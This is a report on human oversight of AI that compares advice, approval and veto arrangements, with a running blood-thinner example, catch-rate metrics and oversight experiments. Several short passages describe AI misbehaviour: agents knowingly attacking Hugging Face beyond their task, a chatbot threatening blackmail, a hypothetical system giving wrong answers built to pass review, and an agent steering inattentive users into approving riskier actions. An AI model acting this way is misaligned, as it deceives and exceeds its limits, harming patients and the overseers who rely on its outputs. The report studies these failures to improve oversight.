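# AI That Advises and AI That Acts Under Human Veto: Where Errors Get Caught

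## Advice, approval and veto

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person monitors an AI system's output and can step in when the system goes wrong. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as one safety layer within broader risk management, and as a job that an organisation must deliberately assign to people trained for it. How well oversight works depends partly on how much the AI system does before those people can intervene.

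An AI system that calculates blood thinner doses for hospital patients might display a dose of 5 milligrams and leave the clinician to order that dose, a different one, or nothing. In this arrangement, called advice, the AI recommends and a person decides and acts. Under approval, the system would fill in the order and send it to the pharmacy once the clinician agrees. Under veto, it would announce the order and send it ten minutes later unless the clinician objects. In each case the clinician is the reviewer, the person who can accept, change or stop what the AI proposes or does.

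The patient and the calculation are the same throughout. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue more generally that designers can choose how much a system does without its user separately from how capable the system is. Designers can make even a very capable system ask before every action.

### The ten-level scale

The distinction is much older than today's AI. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and ranked the ways of dividing the work between operator and computer on a scale from 1 to 10. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control, prints a later version by Sheridan. In brief, with the effect of a silent operator added:

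| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | No action | |
| 2 | Lists all the options | No action | |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | No action | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person agrees | No action | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Action goes ahead | Veto |
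| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Action goes ahead | |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Action goes ahead | |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Action goes ahead | |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the person | Action goes ahead | |

Engineers also call level 5 management by consent and level 6 management by exception. Cummings and Mitchell describe an example of level 6 in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. In their simulator, one operator supervises four armed drones, and at the highest setting the software arms and fires the weapons by itself when preset rules allow it. Up to 30 seconds before each step, a coloured box appears beside the drone's timeline, yellow for arming and red for firing, and the operator can use it to veto the step.

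Level 6 is the highest level at which a person can stop a particular action before it happens. At level 7, as the National Research Council points out, the operator learns what the automation has done but has no influence on the decision. A system that acts and then sends a notification therefore offers no veto. Undoing an action afterwards is a different safeguard, and it works only if the action is reversible.

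Several newer scales cover AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the line from Sheridan and Verplank to the five levels of Feng and colleagues, who name each level after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. An approver signs off on consequential actions and otherwise leaves the agent alone. An observer can read the activity logs and has one control, an emergency switch that shuts off everything the agent is doing. The scheme in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) runs from agents that only propose, through agents that act after approval, to agents that act alone within fixed bounds. Neither scale includes a level for a timed veto on single actions. The observer's off-switch comes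 nearest, but using it to stop one bad action also stops all the good ones.

### Four stages of the work

A single number from 1 to 10 doesn't show which part of the work is automated. Parasuraman and colleagues later separated four stages, which *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture* lists as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. For the blood thinner, the system collects the patient's weight, kidney results and other medicines, estimates from them how the patient will respond, selects a dose of 5 milligrams, and sends the order. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A hospital might fully automate collection and analysis but leave the choice of dose to the clinician.

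Advice, approval and veto differ late in the process, in choosing an action and especially in carrying it out. They can share all the earlier steps, along with any errors made there. If a patient's record contains another patient's weight, the dose will be wrong under all three arrangements, and a reviewer who checks the dose against that record will find that they match.

### The default outcome

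The default outcome is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Suppose the AI gets a dose wrong while the clinician is at another bedside and never looks at the screen. Under advice, nobody writes an order, and under approval, the order waits in a queue, so the wrong dose doesn't reach the pharmacy. Under veto, the order goes to the pharmacy when the ten minutes run out.

Let *p* be the share of wrong outputs to which the reviewer responds in time, and *q* the share of those that the reviewer rejects or corrects. Under approval, a wrong action goes through only if the reviewer responds and says yes, which happens in *p*(1 − *q*) of cases. Under veto, it goes through unless the reviewer responds and says no, so in 1 − *pq* of cases. The difference is 1 − *p*, the share of cases in which the reviewer did nothing. If a clinician responds to 90% of wrong doses in time and rejects 80% of those,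 18% of wrong doses go through under approval and 28% under veto.

This assumes that *p* and *q* stay the same when the arrangement changes, but they may not. People may respond more often when they know that nothing will happen without them, but read less carefully once agreeing has become routine. Approval also withholds a fraction 1 − *p* of the correct doses, so the better default depends on whether a wrong action or a missing one does more harm.

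The default also doesn't protect against a reviewer who responds without looking. Someone who agrees to every order has a *p* of 1 and a *q* of 0, so every wrong dose passes under approval, just as it would under veto. Feng and colleagues list this "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver role. They say a user who has stopped paying attention takes less care over each approval and may approve things unintentionally.

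Lawmakers sometimes set the default themselves. *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act covers systems that identify people from biometric data, such as images of their faces. It bars users from acting on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This is an approval rule with two reviewers, so the action is blocked if either of them doesn't respond. The article allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where the requirement is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

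### Where an error can stop

A wrong dose can be caught or corrected at four points: inside the system before anyone sees it, by the reviewer, by a hard limit, and through monitoring or reversal after the dose is given.

A check inside the system might be a second program that recalculates the dose and holds back any result that differs. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of highly capable AI, recommend "shields" of this general kind, which verify that an AI system's actions are safe. But Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that for sufficiently general systems no procedure can always determine, while the system runs, whether an action will cause harm. The proof concerns the general case, so it does not rule out a useful check on something as narrow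 as a dose.

According to Gaube and colleagues, a reviewer needs both the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it. A clinician who sees that a dose is too high but cannot find the cancel button in time has only the understanding. A reviewer who lacks either one is responsible for harm they have no power to prevent.

A hard limit is a fixed rule that blocks an action and that nobody can override at the time. Hospitals set such limits on infusion pumps, which then refuse to run a drug above a certain rate. According to the National Research Council, pilots of the Airbus A320 could override its protection against extreme manoeuvres only by turning off certain flight control computers, whereas crews could override the "soft" limits on the MD-11 and the Boeing 777. A soft limit is another warning to the reviewer, so it depends on the reviewer's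 attention. A hard limit works without that attention, but it is crude. It will stop a 50 milligram dose for a patient who needs 5, but it will miss a mistaken dose of 7 if 7 is normal for other patients.

Once an AI system has acted, people can only notice an error and try to undo it. Großmann distinguishes synchronous monitoring, which checks actions before the system executes them, from asynchronous monitoring, which reviews them afterwards. A pharmacist who reviews the morning's orders at noon can cancel a wrong one if the nurse has not yet given the drug. Once the patient has swallowed it, finding the error may still allow treatment but cannot prevent the exposure. The catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that are stopped or corrected before they do harm, therefore includes late corrections only when they come in time. Monitoring over weeks helps later patients instead. Gaube and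 colleagues describe developers who watch for a gradual decline in a system's performance and retrain it. The AI Act also provides for late intervention. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's edition, lists reversing an output and interrupting the system with a stop button among an overseer's powers.

Switching from advice to veto changes what happens at review but can leave the other three places where errors get caught unchanged. A clean record under veto may therefore be due more to the pump's limits than to anyone's vigilance.

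### How reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without weighing other evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, in a discussion of hiring software, quotes a formal definition by Mosier and colleagues that describes automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A clinician can agree with the AI without showing this bias, for example by reading the kidney results before ordering the suggested 5 milligrams. A clinician who orders the dose without reading them shows the bias even if the dose is right, and no one will notice the habit until a suggestion is wrong.

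*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, distinguishes two kinds of error people make when they rely on automated aids. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong output, either without checking it against other available information or despite information that contradicts it. For example, a clinician orders a wrong dose of 50 milligrams because the screen suggested it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid failed to detect it. For example, the system gives no warning that a blood thinner clashes with another medicine, and the clinician assumes the combination is safe.

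What counts as a wrong output depends on what the system is for. For software that issues warnings, it may be a false alarm, and in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* a commission error means accepting one. These terms are harder to apply to veto. A reviewer who lets a wrong order go through has done nothing, which looks like an omission error, but the system announced the order and the reviewer could have checked it. A missed veto makes more sense as a commission error, since the reviewer has gone along with a wrong output.

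*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* argues that a fluent, coherent recommendation, particularly from a large language model, makes people put less effort into forming an alternative view of the case and so more likely to accept the recommendation uncritically.

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening, including what the automation is doing and what will probably happen next. People can lose it without making any single identifiable error. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* describes how, in clinical settings, people lose track of which tasks the automation is handling and are unprepared when control returns to them. Overload and fatigue make this worse. The risk is probably greater under veto, because a clinician who writes every order has at least thought about every patient. A clinician who has objected to nothing all night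 may not know whose dose has changed, and so may not know where to look for a wrong dose, even one they might recognise if someone pointed it out.

### Mistaken and misaligned outputs

Shah and colleagues distinguish mistakes from misalignment by whether the AI system knows that its outputs will lead to harm its developer did not intend. An agent that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a transmission line, unaware that the line needs maintenance. Misalignment is when the system knowingly causes such harm, for example by giving confident answers that survive human scrutiny although it knows they are incorrect. Shah and colleagues use "know" very broadly, to include a bias that the system has learned as a kind of instinct.

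The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a misaligned system more loosely, as one with a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Its example is an early chatbot that threatened a user with blackmail, which nobody had intended. Großmann warns against inferring misalignment from harm alone, because an aligned system can do damage by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. The test therefore has to be whether behaviour conflicts with an intention that someone fixed beforehand. A 2026 attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, meets that test better than most cases. METR, an organisation that evaluates such models, investigated the attack. Großmann recounts that agents recognised it was outside what anyone had intended and continued anyway. One explained that the task was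 otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing the same.

In the hospital, a mistaken system reads a weight in pounds as kilograms. A misaligned system might have been rewarded in training whenever clinicians accepted its suggestions, and so propose the dose they are most likely to sign, whatever the patient needs. Both systems could propose the same dose, and a clinician could stop it without knowing the cause. But the unit error doesn't depend on who is checking and will often produce a dose that looks odd, while the system that has learned to get signatures produces wrong doses that look right. Feng and colleagues raise a related worry that a misaligned agent could take advantage of a user's inattention and lead the user step by step to approve riskier actions. A reviewer's success against ordinary mistakes is therefore weak evidence of how the same reviewer would do against a misaligned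 system.

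## How to measure whether errors are caught

Suppose the blood thinner system proposes 10,000 doses in a year and 200 of them are wrong. An automatic check stops 120 of the wrong doses before anyone sees them. The other 80 reach the clinician, who stops 20. A pharmacist who later reviews the orders cancels another 30 in time, and the last 30 harm patients.

| Where | Wrong doses arriving | Stopped or reversed | Catch rate |
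|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Clinician | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Later monitoring | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| Whole system | 200 | 170 | 85% |

The 85% includes errors caught by the software and the pharmacist, so it doesn't prove that clinicians are vigilant. The clinician's own catch rate counts only the errors that reached the clinician, but even that rate doesn't measure how much harm the clinician prevents, because the pharmacist would have caught some of the same errors. If the clinician stopped reviewing, all 80 wrong doses would reach the pharmacist, who would cancel 40 at the same 50% rate. That would leave 40 patients harmed instead of 30, so the clinician's 20 catches spare 10 patients.

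The catch rate means little on its own, because a clinician who rejects every order catches every error. The wrong override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects. If the automatic check holds back no correct doses, the clinician sees all 9,800 of them. Rejecting 98 gives a wrong override rate of 1%, and those 98 patients wait for their medicine or get a worse dose. Whether 20 catches justify 98 wrong overrides depends on how much harm each catch prevents and each wrong override causes. The break-even condition for review, worked out later, expresses this comparison as a formula.

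When orders need a clinician's approval, a clinician who never opens the queue has a perfect catch rate, because no order goes out. A comparison of approval with veto should therefore record unanswered requests separately from rejections.

### Why approval rates and accuracy mislead

Organisations often have approval rates because their software logs every click. A hypothetical clinician B sees the same doses as the clinician above (A), stops 60 of the 80 wrong ones and rejects 58 right ones. A and B each reject 118 doses, so their approval rates are the same.

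| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrong override rate | Approval rate | Share of decisions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician A | 25% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Clinician B | 75% | 0.6% | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| Someone who approves everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.2% |

A and B have the same approval rate, even though B catches three times as many errors. Overall accuracy is no better a guide to how many errors a reviewer catches, because more than 99% of the doses were correct before review. A reviewer who approves everything scores higher than A and almost as high as B.

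Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, separates two things that these figures mix together. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, *c*, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before rejecting. Sensitivity comes straight from the two rates:

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(wrong override rate)

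Here *z* converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 25% becomes −0.67. Clinician A has a *d′* of about 1.7, and B has one of about 3.2. If A became more suspicious but kept the same *d′*, stopping 40 of the 80 wrong doses would mean rejecting about 480 right ones instead of 98. A catch rate can therefore rise because the threshold for rejecting has fallen, without any improvement in judgement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which treats language models as the overseers, proposes that longer records of an AI's work can likewise make overseers reject more correct work without necessarily making them worse at spotting flaws.

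Conversely, *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that two kinds of AI support can leave people equally accurate while shifting their thresholds, which changes the errors they make. Comparing such studies requires checking what the sign of *c* means in each. In *Beyond Accuracy*, a more negative value means a stronger tendency to reject, whereas in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) a negative value means a tendency to accept.

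### Seeded errors

Both rates require someone to know which outputs were wrong, and the most direct way to know is to insert the errors deliberately. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for doing this in science. The evaluator establishes the answer independently, keeps a verified copy, inserts one known error, and then compares the results of a neutral request with those of an explicit instruction to audit. The comparison separates a lack of knowledge from a failure to use it. For example, a clinician who finds the wrong dose only when told to look for one has the knowledge to catch it but isn't using it in ordinary work.

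Seeding also shows which errors reviewers miss. In *Development and validation of a checklist*, medical physicists and trainees reviewed automatically generated radiotherapy plans containing errors. The physicists caught a wrongly scaled dose 25% of the time without a checklist and 75% of the time with one. When the radiation covered the target tissue differently from the prescription, physicists caught the error 50% of the time without the checklist and 100% with it, while trainees caught it 0% and 17% of the time. An average catch rate over all the errors would depend heavily on which ones the researchers chose to include. Obvious errors raise the average, and the errors that designers think to insert are often ones they would recognise themselves.

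How often errors appear in a test also affects the result, because people miss more of what they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. In the hospital example, only about 0.8% of the doses reaching the clinician are wrong, so a test in which half are wrong would probably overstate the share of errors the clinician catches in practice.

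Airports already seed errors in live work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that their systems project pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. This lets managers measure screeners' performance, but it also makes threats more frequent. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested whether such insertions change performance. Students searched for rare letters among similar ones, and the researchers scattered extra trials with known targets among the real ones. In an experiment with 32 students, detection on the real trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The students' eyes went first to shapes resembling the target that appeared most often in the extra trials, though they didn't inspect more of the display. In another experiment, detection didn't improve for targets that never appeared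 in the extra trials.

Searching for letters is very different from checking medical orders, but the result suggests that seeding errors at work can change how well people catch them. If a hospital seeds wrong units every day, its clinicians may get better at catching wrong units, and its test scores will rise even though they miss other errors as often as before.

Reviewers also behave differently when they know someone is watching. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which filming people improved their overall detection, though they still missed rare targets more often than common ones. A catch rate from an announced test therefore better reflects what reviewers can do than what they do on an ordinary night shift.

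### Natural failures

Sometimes an AI system breaks by accident and leaves a record of how people responded. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied the best-known case, at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a statistical tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for risk. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the screen showed a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the call.

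The county later discovered that faulty database queries had fed zeros into the calculation, so the tool had shown the wrong score for some calls. The researchers recalculated the scores it should have shown and compared them with what workers did. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, before and after the county started using the tool, and excluded calls that the law required workers to investigate.

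Workers investigated 66% of all calls that carried the mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they had some ability to spot wrong flags, though not much. They did better when the tool scored a call too low. Among calls showing a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. More than half of the investigated calls with scores that were too low led the agency to open a case, compared with 15% of the others in that range, so the workers' suspicions were often justified.

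Staff were clearly using the tool, because the investigation rate for calls that deserved the mandatory flag rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after it.

The 43% is only roughly a catch rate, because a score counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the model should have calculated, whether or not it was wrong about the child. A mistakenly flagged call may still merit investigation. Many of the miscalculated scores were also close to the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that workers could still hear the call and open the original records, and that they had learned the job before the tool existed. Access to the call and records fits Gaube and colleagues' general requirement that reviewers have access to the signs of an error in time. The tool showed only a number. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the reasons behind it might have exposed the fault or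 persuaded workers not to look further. Today's language models usually give reasons, so the result may not apply to them.

The county knew about its errors because someone eventually found the fault. Usually nobody has a complete list of errors. If the hospital never traced the last 30 injuries back to their doses, its records would show 170 errors and a catch rate of 100%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), on AI systems that do research work inside AI companies, recommends recording for each output whether and how a person reviewed it, what defects were found, how severe they were and how long they took to find. Such records help, but they contain only the defects that someone found.

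When work is checked twice, the number of errors each check finds can be used to estimate how many both missed. Kim, Juneja and Viscariello (2024), in *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, used this approach in a radiotherapy clinic where physicists check each plan twice. Suppose *N* errors occur and each check catches the same share *k* of the errors that reach it. The first check finds *Nk* errors and the second finds *N*(1 − *k*)*k*, so the second number divided by the first is 1 − *k*. In 2,358 chart checks, the clinic's first check found eight dose calculation errors and its second found two, so *k* is 1 − 2/8, or 75%. *N* is then about 11, so about one error probably got past both checks.

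The method assumes that both checks are equally good and that the second is equally likely to catch every remaining error. If some errors are hard for everyone to catch, both checks will miss them and the estimate of *N* will be too low. This is a serious problem when one AI system checks another and both miss the same kinds of error. With counts of eight and two, chance alone could also change the estimate a lot.

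### Random assignment

Random assignment shows what the reviewer would have done without the AI, which seeding or an accident may not. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases the arrested person on a signature or requires a cash deposit. A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in only a random half.

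When the judge could see a recommendation of cash bail, the judge went against it in 162 of 335 cases (48%). When the judge could not see it, the judge's decision differed from it in 195 of 344 cases (57%), so seeing the recommendation made the judge less likely to depart from it. Without the cases decided without the recommendation, an evaluator could easily have mistaken ordinary disagreement for overrides that the judge made after weighing the recommendation.

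It is harder to tell whether the decisions were right, because when a judge requires cash bail, nobody finds out how the person would have behaved if released on a signature. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and random assignment solves part of it. On average, the group whose judges see the recommendation and the group whose judges don't contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Each of these people is either released, and the court can see that the release went well, or has to pay bail unnecessarily, which the court can't see. So if showing the recommendation raises the share of successful releases by two percentage points, it must lower the share of unnecessary cash bail by two points. This gives the change in unnecessary bail, though not the total. The argument assumes that arrested people don't know whether the judge saw the recommendation,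 since knowing might directly affect their behaviour.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the judge the formula's recommendation raised agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions. They also found no significant evidence that it helped the judge override correctly. The formula never ruled alone in the experiment, so they could only calculate a range for how it would have done, but the range was narrow enough to show that the formula would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge did. These are interim results from about 40% of the enrolled cases, and they concern a simple formula, so they are better evidence for the method than for how people work with current AI.

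The same design can compare advice with veto if researchers randomly assign reviewers to one arrangement or the other. They also need to know the correct answers, so many experiments combine random assignment with seeded errors.

### How many people and how many errors

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new screen raises the catch rate from 40% to 60%. Each clinician sees one seeded error, half of them on the old screen and half on the new one. For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, the number needed in each group is roughly

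*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.4)² ≈ 95

Smaller differences take far more people to detect. Telling 40% from 50% takes about 385 people per group, or 770 in all, which is closer to the size of the 1,053-person test of permission prompts for software agents discussed later.

Giving each clinician several errors to catch reduces the number of clinicians needed, but less than proportionally, because a careful person tends to be careful every time. With *m* errors each and a correlation *r* between one person's results, the total number of errors has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. For ten errors each and a correlation of 0.3, that factor is 3.7, so each group needs about 36 clinicians rather than the ten it would need if the results were independent.

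Measuring the catch rate at realistic error rates requires many reviews. At 80 wrong doses in 9,880, a group would have to review about 11,700 doses to see 95 wrong ones. Seeding errors more often saves time, but it also raises the catch rate through the frequency effect. A sensible compromise is to run a large test with frequent errors and a smaller one near the natural rate to see how far the catch rate falls.

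A perfect score also has a margin of error. If a reviewer misses a share *x* of errors, the chance of catching all of *n* independent errors is (1 − *x*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for *x* gives approximately 3/*n*, the highest miss rate consistent with a perfect score at 95% confidence. A reviewer who catches 30 out of 30 errors could still be missing one in ten. Lowering the bound to 1% requires catching 300 out of 300 errors, and the thousands of correct outputs the reviewer approves along the way don't count towards that total.

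## Experiments that change only who acts

To compare advice, approval and veto fairly, researchers have to keep the task and the mistake the same and change only who acts. Psychologists have run experiments of roughly this kind since the 1990s, using simulated spacecraft, drones and power plants. The automated aids were much simpler than today's AI, but their users faced the same problem of noticing when a plausible output was wrong.

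### A wrong diagnosis in a space capsule

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared advice with approval on a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system kept oxygen, pressure and temperature in range automatically until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on, and the operator had to work out which of nine possible faults had occurred and order the right repair. The repair took a minute, during which the operator or the automation had to keep the affected part of the system stable.

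The researchers trained 56 engineering students for most of a day, tested their knowledge, and randomly assigned them to four groups of 14. One group worked without help. A second saw an automatic diagnosis of each fault. A third also saw a list of recommended actions, which the students had to carry out themselves. In the fourth group, the aid carried out the whole repair once the student confirmed it. The second and third groups therefore worked under advice, the fourth worked under approval, and none worked under veto.

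The aid diagnosed the first 18 faults correctly and the 19th incorrectly. The researchers had warned the students that it was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The instrument readings clearly contradicted the wrong diagnosis, and students could open any reading with a click.

| What the aid did | Arrangement | Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
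| Gave a diagnosis | Advice | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 57.1% |
| Gave a diagnosis and recommended actions | Advice | 7 of 14 (50%) | 50% |
| Carried out the repair after confirmation | Approval | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 64.3% |

Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly.

The approval group did best, but the differences between the three aided groups were not statistically significant, and the groups were too small to show that the arrangements work equally well. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between 50% and 35.7% runs from about 22 points in favour of advice to about 51 points in favour of approval. Reliably detecting a true gap of 14.3 points would take about 184 people per group, according to the sample-size formula in the previous section.

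Having an aid made a much bigger difference. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 got the fault wrong, compared with one of the 14 without. Carrying out the repair by hand gave no visible protection, probably because the mistake was in the diagnosis, which all three aids supplied. A student who accepted the diagnosis could carry out every step of the wrong repair correctly.

The aids still improved overall accuracy in this experiment. Aided students got about 100% of the other 18 diagnoses right, compared with 91% for the unaided group. Including the one the aid got wrong, the figures were roughly 98% and 91%.

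Approval did change how people checked. All three groups saw the same diagnoses, but when the aid was right, students in the approval group took an average of 20.9 seconds to order the correct repair, while both advice groups took more than 28 seconds. The approval group also checked the most complex faults less thoroughly. To confirm those faults, students had to operate a control and watch how the system responded. Students who never had to operate the controls during a repair tended to skip that step. Manzey and colleagues suggest that these students carried the habit of not using the controls over from repairing to checking. As a result, the group may have missed some errors it would otherwise have caught, an effect that a larger experiment would reveal.

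### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

In 11 of the 18 failures, the student had opened every reading needed to see that the aid was wrong, so a failure to check can't explain most of them. Students who caught the mistake spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

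The researchers tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the approval aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the instruments had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of those four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the diagnosis, but the actual flow was much lower. Only one student knew that the data contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

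This is a problem for anyone who audits reviewers through software logs, because the log would show that all five students made a complete check. A hospital that records whether clinicians opened the kidney results before approving a dose can identify those who didn't, but it can't tell whether the others took in what they read.

The second experiment also tested whether meeting a mistake makes people more careful. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of those 44 (5%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 (20%) who had not seen an earlier one. On the diagnoses in between, the students who had met an early mistake opened 97% of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92%. The first group's trust in the aid slowly recovered as it got more diagnoses right, but they kept checking. This is the basis for training people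 with deliberate failures, a remedy discussed in a later section. The sessions lasted a few hours at most, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last through months of correct diagnoses.

Contrary to expectation, students who had seen the aid make 20 correct diagnoses were not significantly more likely to follow its wrong one than students who had seen it make five.

Results also varied between experiments when the arrangement stayed the same. Among students who had not yet seen the approval aid fail, 36% followed its mistake in the first experiment and 20% in the second. Manzey and colleagues report shares of 21% and 75% in two earlier studies with a similar task. Those differences are larger than any between advice and approval in the first experiment, so readers can learn very little about the arrangements by comparing a catch rate for advice from one study with a catch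 rate for veto from another.

How far the advice goes can matter even when a person always makes the final choice. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), whose work Manzey and colleagues summarise, gave people different amounts of help with decisions in a simulated military command task. Correct advice improved their decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than people with no aid, most of all when the aid recommended one specific option as the best. An experiment with pilots in icing conditions, described in the next section, had a similar result. In the capsule experiment, adding recommended actions to the diagnosis made no significant difference, perhaps because the actions followed from the diagnosis.

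### Veto and the time to check

An earlier experiment on essentially the same capsule task did include a veto. *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world* (Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues, 2002) compared three levels of help. At the lowest, a computerised guide helped operators find the fault. At the medium level, the aid gave a diagnosis and recommended a repair. At the highest, it also carried out the repair unless the operator vetoed it. In 10% of trials the help failed completely, and operators had to manage alone.

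When the aid was lost, the time needed to identify a fault increased more in the medium group than in the veto group. The researchers had expected the veto group, which had the most automation, to cope worst. While the aid was working, people in the veto group had spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses. Lorenz and colleagues concluded that these operators had more attention to spare for understanding the fault because they did not have to carry out repairs.

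Manzey and colleagues also note that the veto group's repair always started after a fixed interval, so operators gained nothing by finishing their checks early. The other groups could fix the fault sooner by deciding sooner. The extra checking may therefore have come from the guaranteed time rather than the veto itself. Manzey's approval group supports this explanation. The aid carried out their repairs too, but they could start a repair by clicking, and they checked faster and less thoroughly than the advice groups. Strong practice effects make the earlier experiment even harder to interpret.

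If time is what matters, an organisation could get some of the benefit without a veto, for example by disabling the approve button for the first 20 seconds. The experiment doesn't show whether people would use those seconds to check or to do something else. It also provides little evidence about catching errors, because in the failures it studied the aid stopped helping entirely, which is obvious to an operator in a way that a wrong diagnosis is not.

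A veto window can also make people feel rushed. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, students worked through an emergency procedure under both approval and veto. Under veto, they rated the time pressure higher, averaging 28 compared with 19 under approval, and reacted faster to a secondary task. The researchers measured workload and trust but did not count caught errors.

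*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports an experiment that changed only who performed the last step of a task. In both automated conditions, a computer located and identified targets, but the pilot released the weapon in one and the computer released it in the other. People responded faster on a monitoring task when they controlled the release, and the article recommends leaving that step to pilots. The faster responses may mean that people were more alert, but they don't show how many wrong targets people would have rejected.

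### Approval and veto with several drones

Much of the research on approval and veto concerns one person supervising several drones. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Ruff and colleagues (2002) in which people searched for targets with several remotely operated vehicles and performed better under approval than under veto or manual control. Cummings and Mitchell add that people under approval had the best situation awareness, but that a second study by Ruff's group (2004) found no difference. They criticise both studies for assigning a single level of automation to flying, navigating and managing the mission together, which makes it hard to tell which part of the work caused the result.

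In their own simulation, Cummings and Mitchell fully automated the flying and varied only the level of help with scheduling and firing weapons. Twelve people, three at each of four levels, supervised four drones. The first group worked from a table of times and the second from a colour-coded timeline. For the third, the computer also highlighted busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. The fourth had the 30-second veto described earlier, and there was no approval group.

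Each operator completed one session with 7 unexpected events and another with 13. Commanders sometimes withdrew a target that a drone was due to attack. *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer account of the experiment, describes how a red message and a sound alerted operators to the withdrawal. Even so, the drones destroyed eight withdrawn targets, seven of them in the busier session.

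The number of wrong targets destroyed did not differ significantly between the four levels (*p* = 0.878), but with so few people, only a very large difference could have been significant. Each person had about five chances to make this mistake, so each level had at most about 15, and an even split of the errors would be two per level.

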